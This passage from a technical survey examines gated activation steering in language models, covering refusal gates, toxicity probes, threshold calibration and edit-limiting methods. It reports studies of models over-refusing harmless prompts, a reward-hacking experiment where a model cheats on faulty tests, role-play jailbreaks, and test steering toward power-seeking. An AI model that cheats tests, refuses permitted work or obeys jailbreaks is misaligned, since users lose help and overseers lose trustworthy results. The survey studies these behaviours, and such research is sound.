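Hate speech is unlike most other requests, but legal questions overlap with business, crime and health. In the online demonstration, the legal prompt closest to the threshold was about liability for medical malpractice. The pattern makes sense, but it is based on only five conditions.

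Conditional steering also beat a plain instruction to answer questions on only one topic in most of the five cases. Yang and colleagues' comparison was less favourable to steering, but it used a different task and counted many more side effects.

### Other detectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with labels. It learns a direction w and an offset b, and turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1:

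p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Unlike a principal component, w is fit to the labels, so training favors the direction that best separates the two groups, even if the activations vary more along another direction. The probe also uses the sign of w·h, whereas CAST's similarity is the same whether h points along c or away from it.

A probe can work with very little data. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) trained one at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They first compressed each activation to five numbers to reduce the risk of fitting noise. On 600 new comments from the same dataset, the probes classified 76–80% correctly, depending on the model.

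The non-toxic examples should represent the text that must stay unchanged, which isn't always the text the edit aims for. If the edit pushes a model towards refusal phrases, those examples should still be ordinary text, because a probe trained with refusal phrases in that role could trigger steering on everything else.

Probes suit targets that a single boundary can separate and for which developers can find at least a few dozen labelled examples. If the labels are useless, the probe's output settles around 0.5. DSAS scales the edit by that output, so a failed probe leaves steering on all the time at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe fallback because it does no worse than ordinary steering, but it would bring back the side effects that the gate was meant to prevent.

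A nearest-neighbour gate stores the activations of labelled examples and finds the ones closest to those of each new prompt. If most of these examples are labelled as prompts to steer, the gate turns steering on. This could work well when the prompts to steer fall into several unrelated groups, such as medical questions and requests for malware, which might not share a direction in the model's activations. Developers can also correct a mistake by adding an example, without retraining.

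The lookup requires storage and search time. Keeping one activation for each of CAST's 8,100 training prompts would take about 66 megabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. The lookup also works only if the stored examples cover the prompts users send. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this kind of gate, so it is unclear whether it would do better than a probe.

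Developers can instead run a separate classifier on the prompt's text and steer when it flags the prompt. The classifier uses extra memory and adds a short delay. This approach makes most sense when a good classifier already exists, as it does for toxicity, or when several language models need the same trigger. Condition vectors and probes depend on one model's activations, so developers have to rebuild them for each model. The same classifier shouldn't also score the results, because the evaluation would miss the same cases as the trigger.

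### Checking every token

DSAS runs its probe on every token in the prompt and the answer, so steering can start when the text turns toxic and fade when the toxicity ends. The probe's output also sets the strength of the edit, which a later section covers. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With always-on steering, the model continued with remarks about computer code. When the probe gated the steering, the model wrote a normal story, even though the steering coefficient was twice as large.

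The probes locate toxic text only roughly because they learn from each sentence's average activation. The researchers compared the probes' scores with human labels of the toxic words in 2,000 online posts. Within a toxic post, a toxic token scored higher than a non-toxic one 70–76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Checking every token also slowed generation by about 2–6% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, compared with the same steering without a gate.

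Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also ran CAST on toxicity, with capability tests. For each method, they reported the setting with the least toxicity that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, relative to the unsteered model. The small losses in the table are therefore partly a result of that rule. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic output, followed by MMLU accuracy:

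| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
| Always-on difference in means | 13.7 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 73.1 |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 73.0 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that a gate helps, because both rows use the same vector. Adding the probe cut toxicity by a further 1 to 5 percentage points with almost no change in MMLU accuracy.

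CAST had little effect on Gemma 2 2B, good or bad, because its gate seldom fired. The F1 score did not indicate this, since it was 73% both on Gemma and on the smaller Qwen model, where CAST more than halved toxicity. On the larger Qwen model, CAST preserved MMLU accuracy better than DSAS but reduced toxicity slightly less.

This comparison may be unfair to CAST. The researchers searched only for thresholds between 0 and 0.05, although Lee and colleagues had found much higher ones on some models. On the smaller Qwen model, the selected threshold was 0.049, close to the upper limit, so a better one may lie above that range. The two methods also edited different parts of the network.

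In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) compared the two detectors under more equal conditions. They describe their version of CAST as a gate that checks each token, unlike the original, and they steered at the same layer with both methods. Under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, CAST cut the share of toxic output on Gemma-3 4B from 6.5% to 3.7%, and DSAS cut it to 3.5%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the share fell from 6.4% to 3.6% with CAST and to 4.1% with DSAS. The detectors performed about equally well, which suggests that DSAS's advantage in the earlier comparison came at least partly from when it checked or how the researchers had set up CAST.

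With either gate, the model also had lower perplexity than with always-on steering at the same level of toxicity. But a gate didn't always help. When Fereidouni and colleagues used strong steering to remove concepts such as "football" from Qwen-3 1.7B's output, the model scored lower on MMLU with CAST than with always-on steering.

Whether to check the prompt or every token depends mostly on where the unwanted content appears. Checking the prompt suits refusal, because the request usually contains the reason to refuse and the model has to decide before it starts answering. A token-level gate could undo a refusal halfway through if it turned steering off once the text of the refusal looked harmless. Checking every token suits toxicity and other problems that can emerge in the answer to an innocent prompt, but in a long answer the gate has many more chances to fire by mistake.

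## Setting the threshold and keeping false triggers rare

A looser threshold triggers steering on more of the prompts that developers want to steer, but also on more of the others. Lee and colleagues showed that moving CAST's threshold widens or narrows the set of prompts that trigger steering. They didn't explore this further and used the threshold with the best F1 score, which can be a poor choice for a model with real users.

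### True and false trigger rates

The true trigger rate, t, is the share of target prompts on which the gate fires. The false trigger rate, f, is the share of all other prompts on which it fires. Neither rate depends on how common the target prompts are, but the F1 score does. Here are two invented thresholds for the same gate:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True trigger rate | 90% | 70% |
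| False trigger rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| F1 if half of prompts are harmful | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| F1 if 1% of prompts are harmful | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The loose threshold performs better than the stricter one on balanced data, but much worse when harmful prompts are rare. Lee and colleagues' search used balanced data, so it would have picked the loose one.

Calculating F1 on a realistic mix helps, but F1 still treats a miss and a false trigger as equally bad. If a miss costs C_miss and a false trigger costs C_false, the gate should fire whenever

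probability that the prompt is harmful > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as costly, the gate should fire at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

That probability has to reflect the real mix of prompts too. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts gives a prompt a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only 1% of real prompts are harmful, multiplying those odds by 1/99 corrects them to about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8%. The gate should still fire if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false trigger, but not if they are equally bad.

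### An example with rare harmful prompts

Suppose that Qwen 1.5 1.8B, steered with CAST, receives 100,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful. The refusal rates in this illustration come from Lee and colleagues' test, but the 1% is an assumption, and real prompts would differ from the test prompts.

In a test with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the model refused 90.67% of the harmful prompts and 2.20% of the harmless ones. That made 408 correct refusals and 11 wrong ones, so 97% of its refusals were correct. If the model instead received 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless prompts, the same rates would produce 907 correct refusals and 2,178 wrong ones, so only 29% would be correct.

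Without steering, the model would have refused 458 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Steering therefore adds 449 correct refusals and 2,178 wrong ones, or almost five wrong refusals for each extra correct one. The ratio changes quickly with the share of harmful prompts:

| Harmful share of prompts | Correct share of refusals | Wrong refusals per extra correct one |
|---|---|---|
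| 50% | 98% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 29% | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 49 |

Five wrong refusals may be acceptable if the extra correct one prevents something serious. Conditional steering also produces far fewer wrong refusals than always-on steering, which would refuse about 95,400 of the harmless prompts. But if 1% of prompts are harmful and the refusal rate on them stays the same, a developer who wants 90% of refusals to be correct has to cut wrong refusals from 2.2% of harmless prompts to about 0.1%.

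Rates this low are hard to measure. Eleven wrong refusals in 500 prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 1.2% to 3.9%, or 1,200 to 3,900 wrong refusals in the example. To be 95% confident that a false trigger rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without any false triggers.

These figures are refusal rates, but the gate probably fires on harmless prompts about as often as the model refuses them. The unsteered model refused none of these prompts, so the gate must have caused all 11 refusals. Always-on steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the same prompts, so the gate probably fired on about 2.3% of them.

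### The average damage of a gated edit

Steering changes nothing while the gate is closed. Out of N prompts that the developer doesn't want to steer, the gate wrongly fires on f × N. If those prompts lose D points on average, the total loss is f × N × D. Dividing by N gives the average:

average loss = f × D

If steering every prompt would lower a benchmark score by 8 points, steering 2% of prompts by mistake would lower it by 0.16 points on average. That is less than one answer on a 500-question benchmark (0.2 points), so an ordinary capability test would probably miss the damage.

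D is the loss on the prompts that trigger the gate by mistake. It may differ from the average loss from always-on steering, because false triggers aren't a random sample and tend to resemble the target. For example, a question about killing a Python process shares some vocabulary with harmful requests, so its activation may already be closer to the point where the model refuses, and the same amount of steering may be more likely to cause a refusal. If wrongly triggered prompts lost 24 points instead of 8, the average loss would be 0.48 points. A developer can measure D by collecting false triggers and running each one with steering on and off.

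False triggers can also fall mostly on certain users. If the gate fires on 30% of the questions that nurses ask about drug doses, the average loss on those questions is 2.4 points at the same D of 8, even though the average over all users is still 0.16.

### What gating changed in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues tested the CAST gate with all five of their steering methods. They compared this gated setting, which has no limit on KL divergence, with the two settings described earlier, one with that limit (filtered) and one without it (unfiltered).

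The gated and unfiltered runs mostly used the same layers and coefficients, so comparing them gives a fairly clean test of the gate.

The gate worked best for removing refusal. It kept the effectiveness of the unfiltered setting, while entanglement (the typical change in off-target scores) stayed close to that of the filtered setting. For hallucination, the gated setting was usually the most effective of the three and added little entanglement. With the gate, the difference-in-means method reduced Gemma-2-2B's errors by 54.5% on a test of whether the model notices that a document contradicts itself.

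The gate failed on bias because it fired too often. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bias prompts being too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, which came from the public Alpaca collection. That may be only part of the reason, because for implicit bias (stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions), 8 of the 15 gates separated the two sets of prompts almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 or more. Unlike the Alpaca instructions, the bias questions were multiple-choice, so a gate could score highly by detecting that format, and it would then fire on the benchmark's other multiple-choice tests. The researchers published F1 scores and thresholds but not how often each gate fired on each dataset, which would help show whether this happened.

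A moderate F1 score can be just as misleading. The gates for steering Gemma-2-2B away from inventing facts scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Siu and colleagues had 200 validation questions for this target and 171 ordinary instructions. A gate that fired on all 371 would score 0.70, so some of these gates may have been barely selective.

Gating also didn't prevent serious side effects when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce intrinsic hallucination, which means contradicting or misusing a document in the prompt. The model complied with harmful requests more often, became far more biased in its judgements of toxic statements, and did worse on moral questions. Steering only affects the model when the gate fires, so the gate must have fired on many prompts unrelated to the target. The gate's F1 score ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on the steering method, compared with 0.94 to nearly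 1 for the refusal gates on the same model.

The gated setting had no limit on KL divergence, which probably made this worse. The PCA method, for example, used a coefficient of 3 in the gated setting but only 1 in the filtered one. In the formula above, a gate lowers f but a stronger edit raises D, so the average damage falls only if the drop in f outweighs the rise in D. Siu and colleagues didn't test a gate together with the limit, so we don't know whether the combination would have protected the model.

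They also took a shortcut by reusing one of the candidate steering vectors as the gate's condition vector. A direction chosen specifically for detection might have led to fewer mistakes.

### Over-triggering on prompts that sound harmful

Later evaluations of gates for harmful requests use harder prompts than the everyday instructions in Lee and colleagues' test. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, measures how often models steered with CAST and other selective methods answer XSTest's safe prompts, and also tests them on mathematics and general instructions. The XSTest prompts are a better test of over-refusal than everyday instructions, but the results don't show how often the gate triggers falsely, because a model may still answer if the gate triggers and the edit is too weak to make it refuse.

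In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) use a linear probe as the gate. The probe scores each prompt once, and if it fires, they add a refusal vector for the whole answer. With this gate, over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts was 2.0%, the same as for the unsteered model.

The result was much worse on the hard part of OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The probe wrongly flagged 21% of the prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of those, which raised the overall refusal rate from 32.5% without steering to 46.3%.

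The probe's mistakes were no more likely to fall on prompts the model already refused, and most of them became new refusals. The flagged prompts that the steered model refused make up about 19.7% of the set (94% of 21%). The remaining refusals, 26.6% of the set, must have happened with the gate closed, so the unsteered model would have refused those prompts too. Subtracting them from the unsteered model's total refusals leaves about 6% of the set, which are flagged prompts it would also have refused. The unsteered model would therefore have refused about 28% of the flagged prompts and 34% of the rest.

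A simpler system that returned a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired had an over-refusal rate of 47.5%. Steering had only a slightly lower rate, because it nearly always produced a refusal once triggered. For this kind of edit, reducing false triggers matters much more than how the model words the refusal.

The difference between XSTest and OR-Bench probably comes partly from the training data. Bosco and Srinivasan trained their probe on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and matched one set of prompts to XSTest in template and length. OR-Bench is a better guide to how the gate handles unfamiliar prompts. However, its hard prompts are much more difficult than ordinary traffic, so a 21% false trigger rate there doesn't mean the gate would fire on 21% of everyday requests.

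### Choosing calibration data

The data for setting a threshold should include near misses, prompts that resemble the target but shouldn't trigger steering. For a harm gate, these include safe questions about weapons, drugs or crime. Without them, the gate can separate harmful from harmless prompts by subject or tone rather than by harm. Bosco and Srinivasan checked for this with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts similar in wording and structure. A probe that used only surface features ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while their activation probe did so 99% of the time.

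The probe's training data also included both harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreak templates. If templates had appeared only around harmful prompts, the probe could have learned to fire on the template regardless of the request inside it.

Near misses also need to be varied. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the hardest category of XSTest out of the training data, the probe's ranking accuracy on that category was 78%, compared with almost 100% on the matched pairs. A developer can likewise leave out one kind of near miss at a time to get some idea of how the gate will handle kinds nobody anticipated.

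Near misses are rarer in real use than in a test set, so a developer also needs a sample of real traffic with the usual mix of code, documents, multiple-choice questions and small talk. To allow a false trigger rate of 0.5%, the developer can score 10,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 50 of them trigger the gate. The developer can then check the true trigger rate at that threshold to see how much protection is left.

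Before setting the threshold, someone has to label the highest-scoring prompts so that harmful ones aren't counted as false triggers. If 1% of a 10,000-prompt sample is harmful, those 100 or so prompts could fill all 50 places above the threshold and make it far too strict. The developer should then measure the false-trigger rate again on new prompts, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

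Fixing the false trigger rate also allows a fair comparison between detectors. Bosco and Srinivasan compared their detectors at 5%, which would be high for everyday use. At that rate, the gate in the earlier example would fire on 4,950 harmless prompts.

A developer should calculate the false trigger rate for each language and, if necessary, set separate thresholds. A change of language might shift the activations of every prompt, whatever its content. In the online demonstration of CAST described earlier, legal and general prompts differed by less than 0.02 in similarity, so even a small shift could put most prompts on the same side of the threshold. If most of the traffic is in English, this might not show up in the overall false trigger rate. Siu and colleagues used only English data, so their results can't show how often a gate misfires in other languages.

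Long conversations give a gate more chances to misfire. If it checks every new message and has a 2% false trigger rate, the chance of at least one false trigger in 20 messages is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, assuming the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because messages in a conversation share a subject and much of the same text, so some users would see repeated false triggers and others would see none.

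Length can also affect the score. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging activations over all tokens may bias it by length, and suggest that the last token may be more informative for longer examples. Bosco and Srinivasan found that tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that checked every token would keep firing. They therefore make one decision per prompt. In a chat, however, the earlier exchange usually becomes part of the next prompt, so one false trigger could make another more likely. Calibration data should therefore contain whole conversations, including some in which the model has already refused a harmless request.

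## Limiting the size of the edit once it is triggered

Even when a gate fires on the right prompt, the edit can do damage, because the vector may be larger than the prompt requires or may change features unrelated to the target. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose that the model refuses once an activation's component along u reaches 7. A harmful prompt at (4, 4) has a component of 5.6, so it needs to move only 1.4 along u. Adding the full vector v = (3, 4) moves it by 5, to (7, 8), which raises the first coordinate, formality, from 4 to 7. Multiplying v by 0.28 before adding it would be enough to produce a refusal and would raise formality only to 4.84.

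Even the smaller edit makes the text slightly more formal, so besides choosing the right strength, some methods restrict which parts of the activation can change, or in which directions.

### Varying the strength with the input

CAST's gate is either on or off, whereas DSAS scales the edit by its probe's output, p(h). If T(h) is the activation after the full edit, the formula is:

h' = (1 − p(h)) × h + p(h) × T(h)

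When the edit adds αv, this simplifies to h' = h + p(h) × αv. A token with a probe score of 0.3 gets 30% of the full edit.

Each layer's probe reads activations that earlier layers have already edited. If the early edits have moved a token away from the toxic region, the later probes should give it a lower score and steer it less. But p(h) is the probe's estimate of how likely a token is to be toxic, not of how much steering it needs. For example, a mild insult may be easy to recognise but need only a small edit.

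The formula works for other edits too. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied it to LinEAS, which rescales and shifts each number in an activation by learned amounts. They also trained the gate and the LinEAS edit together. When they rewarded only the removal of toxicity, the gate stayed almost fully open on every token because nothing penalized an open gate. They fixed this by adding a penalty for changing the activations of harmless control sentences.

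The table gives the percentage of toxic output, followed by MMLU accuracy, under the same limits on lost capability as in the earlier DSAS comparison:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
| LinEAS, always on | 9.8 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 73.8 |
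| LinEAS and gate trained together | 5.2 / 60.0 | 1.6 / 52.1 | 12.9 / 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |

DSAS reduced toxicity on all three models with almost no further loss of accuracy. The results for the largest model are mixed, although the paper concludes that DSAS consistently outperforms CAST. CAST left 11.1% of that model's output toxic, and of the five DSAS versions, only the difference-in-means version did better, at 9.8%.

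Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use gates of the same form to steer several traits at once. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a vector v and a gate G for each trait:

h' = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

Training rewards edits that make the activations of bad answers statistically resemble those of good ones. Three penalties limit the edits:

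- The first penalises any gate that opens on good answers.
- The second penalises the total gate output on bad answers, so that only a few vectors act on each token.
- The third penalises overlap between the vectors, so that making a model more helpful is less likely to make it more biased.

MAT-Steer then rescales the edited activation to its original length. In the two-dimensional example, adding v to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which rescaling shrinks to about (1.6, 1.6). An activation can therefore move at most twice its own length, however strong the vectors are. But the overlap penalty protects only the listed traits, so a vector can still overlap with an unlisted feature such as formality.

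The researchers tested MAT-Steer on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen 2.5 7B. They report an average accuracy gain of 3% on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, with no loss of general capability. GPT-4 also rated written answers, and MAT-Steer scored higher than the strongest earlier steering method 55.8% of the time. Each answer's score averaged five ratings, including verbosity and complexity, so a longer answer could win without being more helpful. The nine baselines in this comparison did not include CAST.

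AdaSteer, a 2025 defence against jailbreaks, also replaces the fixed coefficient α with a learned function α(h). It sets the steering strength from learned signals of rejection and harmfulness, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026).

### Editing only the dimensions that carry the concept

GAPS, a method from Fereidouni and colleagues, changes only some of the numbers in the activation, whereas a weaker edit still changes all of them. GAPS works on top of a gate such as CAST or DSAS and applies two tests to each number, which the researchers call a neuron.

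The first test finds neurons that carry information about the concept. For each neuron, the researchers calculate how often a random toxic example produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A neuron with no information would score 50%. They keep a neuron if its score differs from 50% by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. They run this test once, before the model is in use.

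This threshold depends on the amount of data. With 700 examples of each kind, a neuron has to score below about 39% or above 61%. With the 5,000 of each kind in the toxicity experiment, a score below about 46% or above 54% is enough. Passing the test therefore shows that a neuron's information is not just chance, but the amount may be small.

The second test runs at every token and asks whether the neuron's current value looks more toxic or more non-toxic. It assumes that the values in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and compares the heights of the two curves:

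P(toxic) = toxic height / (toxic height + non-toxic height)

GAPS edits the neuron only if this probability is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

- At a current value of 1.5, the toxic curve has a height of 0.352 and the non-toxic curve 0.130. The probability is 0.352 / 0.482 = 0.73, so GAPS edits the neuron. The steering vector's entry for this neuron is 0 − 2 = −2, so a coefficient of 1 moves it to −0.5.
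- At a current value of 0.4, the heights are 0.111 and 0.368. The probability is 0.23, so GAPS leaves the neuron alone, even if the rest of the activation looks toxic.

When the two spreads are equal, the boundary lies halfway between the averages. When they are unequal, GAPS can move a neuron away from both averages. For example, if the toxic values had a standard deviation of 2, a value of −3 would count as toxic with a probability of 0.66, because the wider curve is higher far from the centre, and GAPS would push the neuron to −5. Such values should be rare, but the example shows that the test determines only whether to move a neuron, not how far or whether the direction makes sense.

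The complete formula multiplies the ordinary edit by the token-level gate g and the two tests, each of which gives 0 or 1 for every neuron:

h' = h + α × g(h) × (test 1 × test 2 × v)

The table shows the effect on toxicity. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic output, then the average probability (in percent) that the model assigned to the right MMLU answer, then perplexity, where lower is better:

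| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 / 58.6 / 16.06 | 6.42 / 53.9 / 13.43 |
| CAST | 3.70 / 57.0 / 15.88 | 3.56 / 55.0 / 14.00 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 / 56.9 / 15.70 | 2.12 / 54.6 / 14.02 |
| DSAS | 3.52 / 57.3 / 15.76 | 4.06 / 54.5 / 13.80 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 / 56.9 / 16.54 | 2.32 / 53.8 / 14.07 |

Adding GAPS to CAST cut the remaining toxicity by about 40% on both models and hardly changed the capability scores. The comparison mostly isolates the effect of GAPS because the gate is the same with and without it.

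The most striking result, 0.48% toxicity on Gemma, came with slightly more damage than DSAS alone. Using only the two-Gaussian test kept the damage closer to that of DSAS alone and still cut toxicity to 1.26%, with an MMLU score of 57.2 and a perplexity of 15.29. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on accepting more damage. The researchers chose the threshold of seven standard deviations on this same combination of model, gate and task. That probably had little effect, since thresholds from five to nine all left toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%.

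GAPS helped less when the goal was to stop a model from mentioning concepts such as "football". On Qwen-3, combining GAPS with CAST reduced mentions to 61% of the unsteered level, compared with 67% for CAST alone.

### Leaving harmless inputs nearly unchanged

The edit itself can also be built so that it almost vanishes on harmless inputs. AlphaSteer, a 2025 method for steering refusal, replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix M:

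h' = h + λMh

Here λ sets the strength. The matrix M is trained to map harmful activations to the refusal vector, under the constraint that Mh is close to zero for harmless activations h. This is called a null-space constraint because a matrix's null space is the set of inputs it maps to zero.

In the two-dimensional example, the direction n = (−1, 2) is perpendicular to the harmless average (2, 1). Let M multiply v by (h·n)/5. The harmful average (5, 5) has h·n = 5 and gets all of v, while the harmless average has h·n = 0 and gets none. But a new harmless prompt at (2, 1.5) has h·n = 1 and gets a fifth of v, so the protection depends on how well the harmless prompts used to choose n represent new ones.

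Real harmless prompts vary in far more than one direction. Protecting all of those directions might leave too little room to steer, so in practice the constraint has to be approximate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix also has about 16.8 million entries, compared with 4,097 parameters for a probe. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the matrix's size makes AlphaSteer likely to fit noise when there are few examples.

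AlphaSteer cut toxic output from 25.5% to 11.4% on the smaller Qwen model, from 18.5% to 6.9% on Gemma, and from 29.4% to 16.3% on the larger Qwen model. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.8, 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. AlphaSteer removed about as much toxicity as CAST on the smaller Qwen model, more on Gemma and less on the larger Qwen model. However, these figures come from the designers of a competing method, and AlphaSteer was built for refusal rather than to reduce toxicity.

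*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) applies a similar constraint inside the attention mechanism. Attention compares a vector for the current token, called a query, with a vector for each earlier token, called a key. A higher dot product between the two gives that earlier token more weight. Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

Adding a steering vector r to the query changes each token's attention score by r·k, up to a scaling factor, where k is the token's key. The attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so they change only if r·k differs between tokens. Attention can then move away from the few tokens that matter for the task. In one example, a steered model wrote that a maths problem was missing the price of a pizza, although the price was there.

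SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections) removes the part of r that shifts attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. Suppose r = (3, 4), an important token has the key (1, 0), and an unimportant one has the key (3, 1).

1. Adding r raises the important token's score by 3 and the unimportant token's by 13, so attention moves towards the unimportant one.
2. The difference between the keys is d = (2, 1). SKOP subtracts the part of r that lies along d, which gives r' = (3, 4) − 2 × (2, 1) = (−1, 2).
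3. Adding r' changes both scores by −1, so the balance between the two tokens doesn't change.

With real data, SKOP averages over many pairs of tokens from ordinary tasks and removes the few directions that account for 90% of the differences. It does this only in the 20% of heads most at risk and steers the others as usual.

This selectivity is necessary. When the researchers adapted AlphaSteer's constraint to keep all attention weights fixed, they lost most of the steering effect after removing directions that explained only 20% of the variation in the keys. The directions needed for steering overlapped heavily with those they were trying to protect.

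The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, and the other rows are percentages. The researchers steered towards power-seeking and wealth-seeking only as tests. Corrigibility means accepting correction from people.

| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | CAST | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.04 | 2.51 |
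| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 2.28 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 40.5 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 41.8 | 66.6 |

SKOP steered almost as strongly as the unprojected vector and avoided most of the damage, although accuracy in mathematics still fell by 8.6 points. It has no gate, so these results come from steering every input.

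SKOP also helped with long prompts. The researchers steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks on a task that required finding a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The model found the fact 98% of the time without steering, 88% with SKOP and 73% with the unprojected vector.

CAST did surprisingly badly in this comparison. Its gate must have opened on many maths problems, because the mathematics score would have stayed at 75.2% if the gate had stayed closed. But in the DSAS comparison, CAST lost less than 2 points on MMLU. One reason for the gap is that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues limited the damage when they chose each method's strength. Luo and colleagues chose the strength with the largest steering effect, which favours methods with built-in protection.

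In all of these comparisons, the researchers tuned both their own method and CAST. They know their own method better and have more reason to look for settings that suit it, so a lead over CAST in one of these papers is weaker evidence than the same lead in an independent test.

### Capping an activation at the edge of its normal range

Capping combines the gate and the edit in one rule. An activation moves only if its projection onto a direction falls outside a chosen range, and then only as far as the edge. With u as a direction of length one and τ as the limit, the two versions are:

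upper limit: h' = h − max(0, h·u − τ) × u

lower limit: h' = h + max(0, τ − h·u) × u

In the two-dimensional example, the harmless prompt has a component of 2 along u and the harmful one has 7. An upper limit of 3 leaves the harmless prompt at (2, 1) and moves the harmful one from (5, 5) to (2.6, 1.8), where its component is 3. Subtracting v from both would move the harmless prompt to (−1, −3), far from its normal position.

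Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping along an assistant direction in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. In long conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, the models tended to drift from this role, and in some cases they encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. The researchers found the direction by subtracting the average activation during role-play from the average during ordinary answers.

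They then set a lower limit on the projection along this axis. To choose it, they collected 912,000 samples in which the models either answered normally or played other characters. A limit at the 25th percentile of the samples' projections gave the best balance between safety and capability. Applying the limit to one layer had too little effect, so they applied it to layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

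The test for harm used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Reported performance did not fall on IFEval (541 problems), GSM8K (1,000 problems), MMLU Pro (1,400 problems from a harder version of MMLU) or EQ-Bench (171 problems testing emotional intelligence).

Some settings slightly raised some scores. But when choosing the settings, the researchers added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they reported, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

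Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time across the models in the study, so after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still work.

The cap probably also moved a good share of normal assistant answers slightly, because its limit, the 25th percentile, was close to the average projection of those answers, and any that fell below it were changed. This makes the benchmark results more informative, since they probably include many answers that the cap changed.

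*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) compares capping with plain addition on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers steered the model away from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They gave it programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and the original problems to check its ability.

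Capping suited this task because the projection onto the cheating direction seemed to spike shortly before the model cheated. An upper limit can remove such spikes and leave most of the reasoning alone. The main results were:

| Method | Cheated on faulty problems | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27% | 75% |
| Capping | 3% or less | no significant change |
| Adding an optimised vector | 0% | 82% |
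| Written instructions against cheating | 2% | not given here |

Plain addition gave the strongest result, using a vector the researchers trained directly to make honest replies more likely. Capping changes the activations less, but it didn't produce a better outcome in this experiment. The rise from 75% to 82% may be partly noise, since the tests were expensive to run and the study covered only one model.

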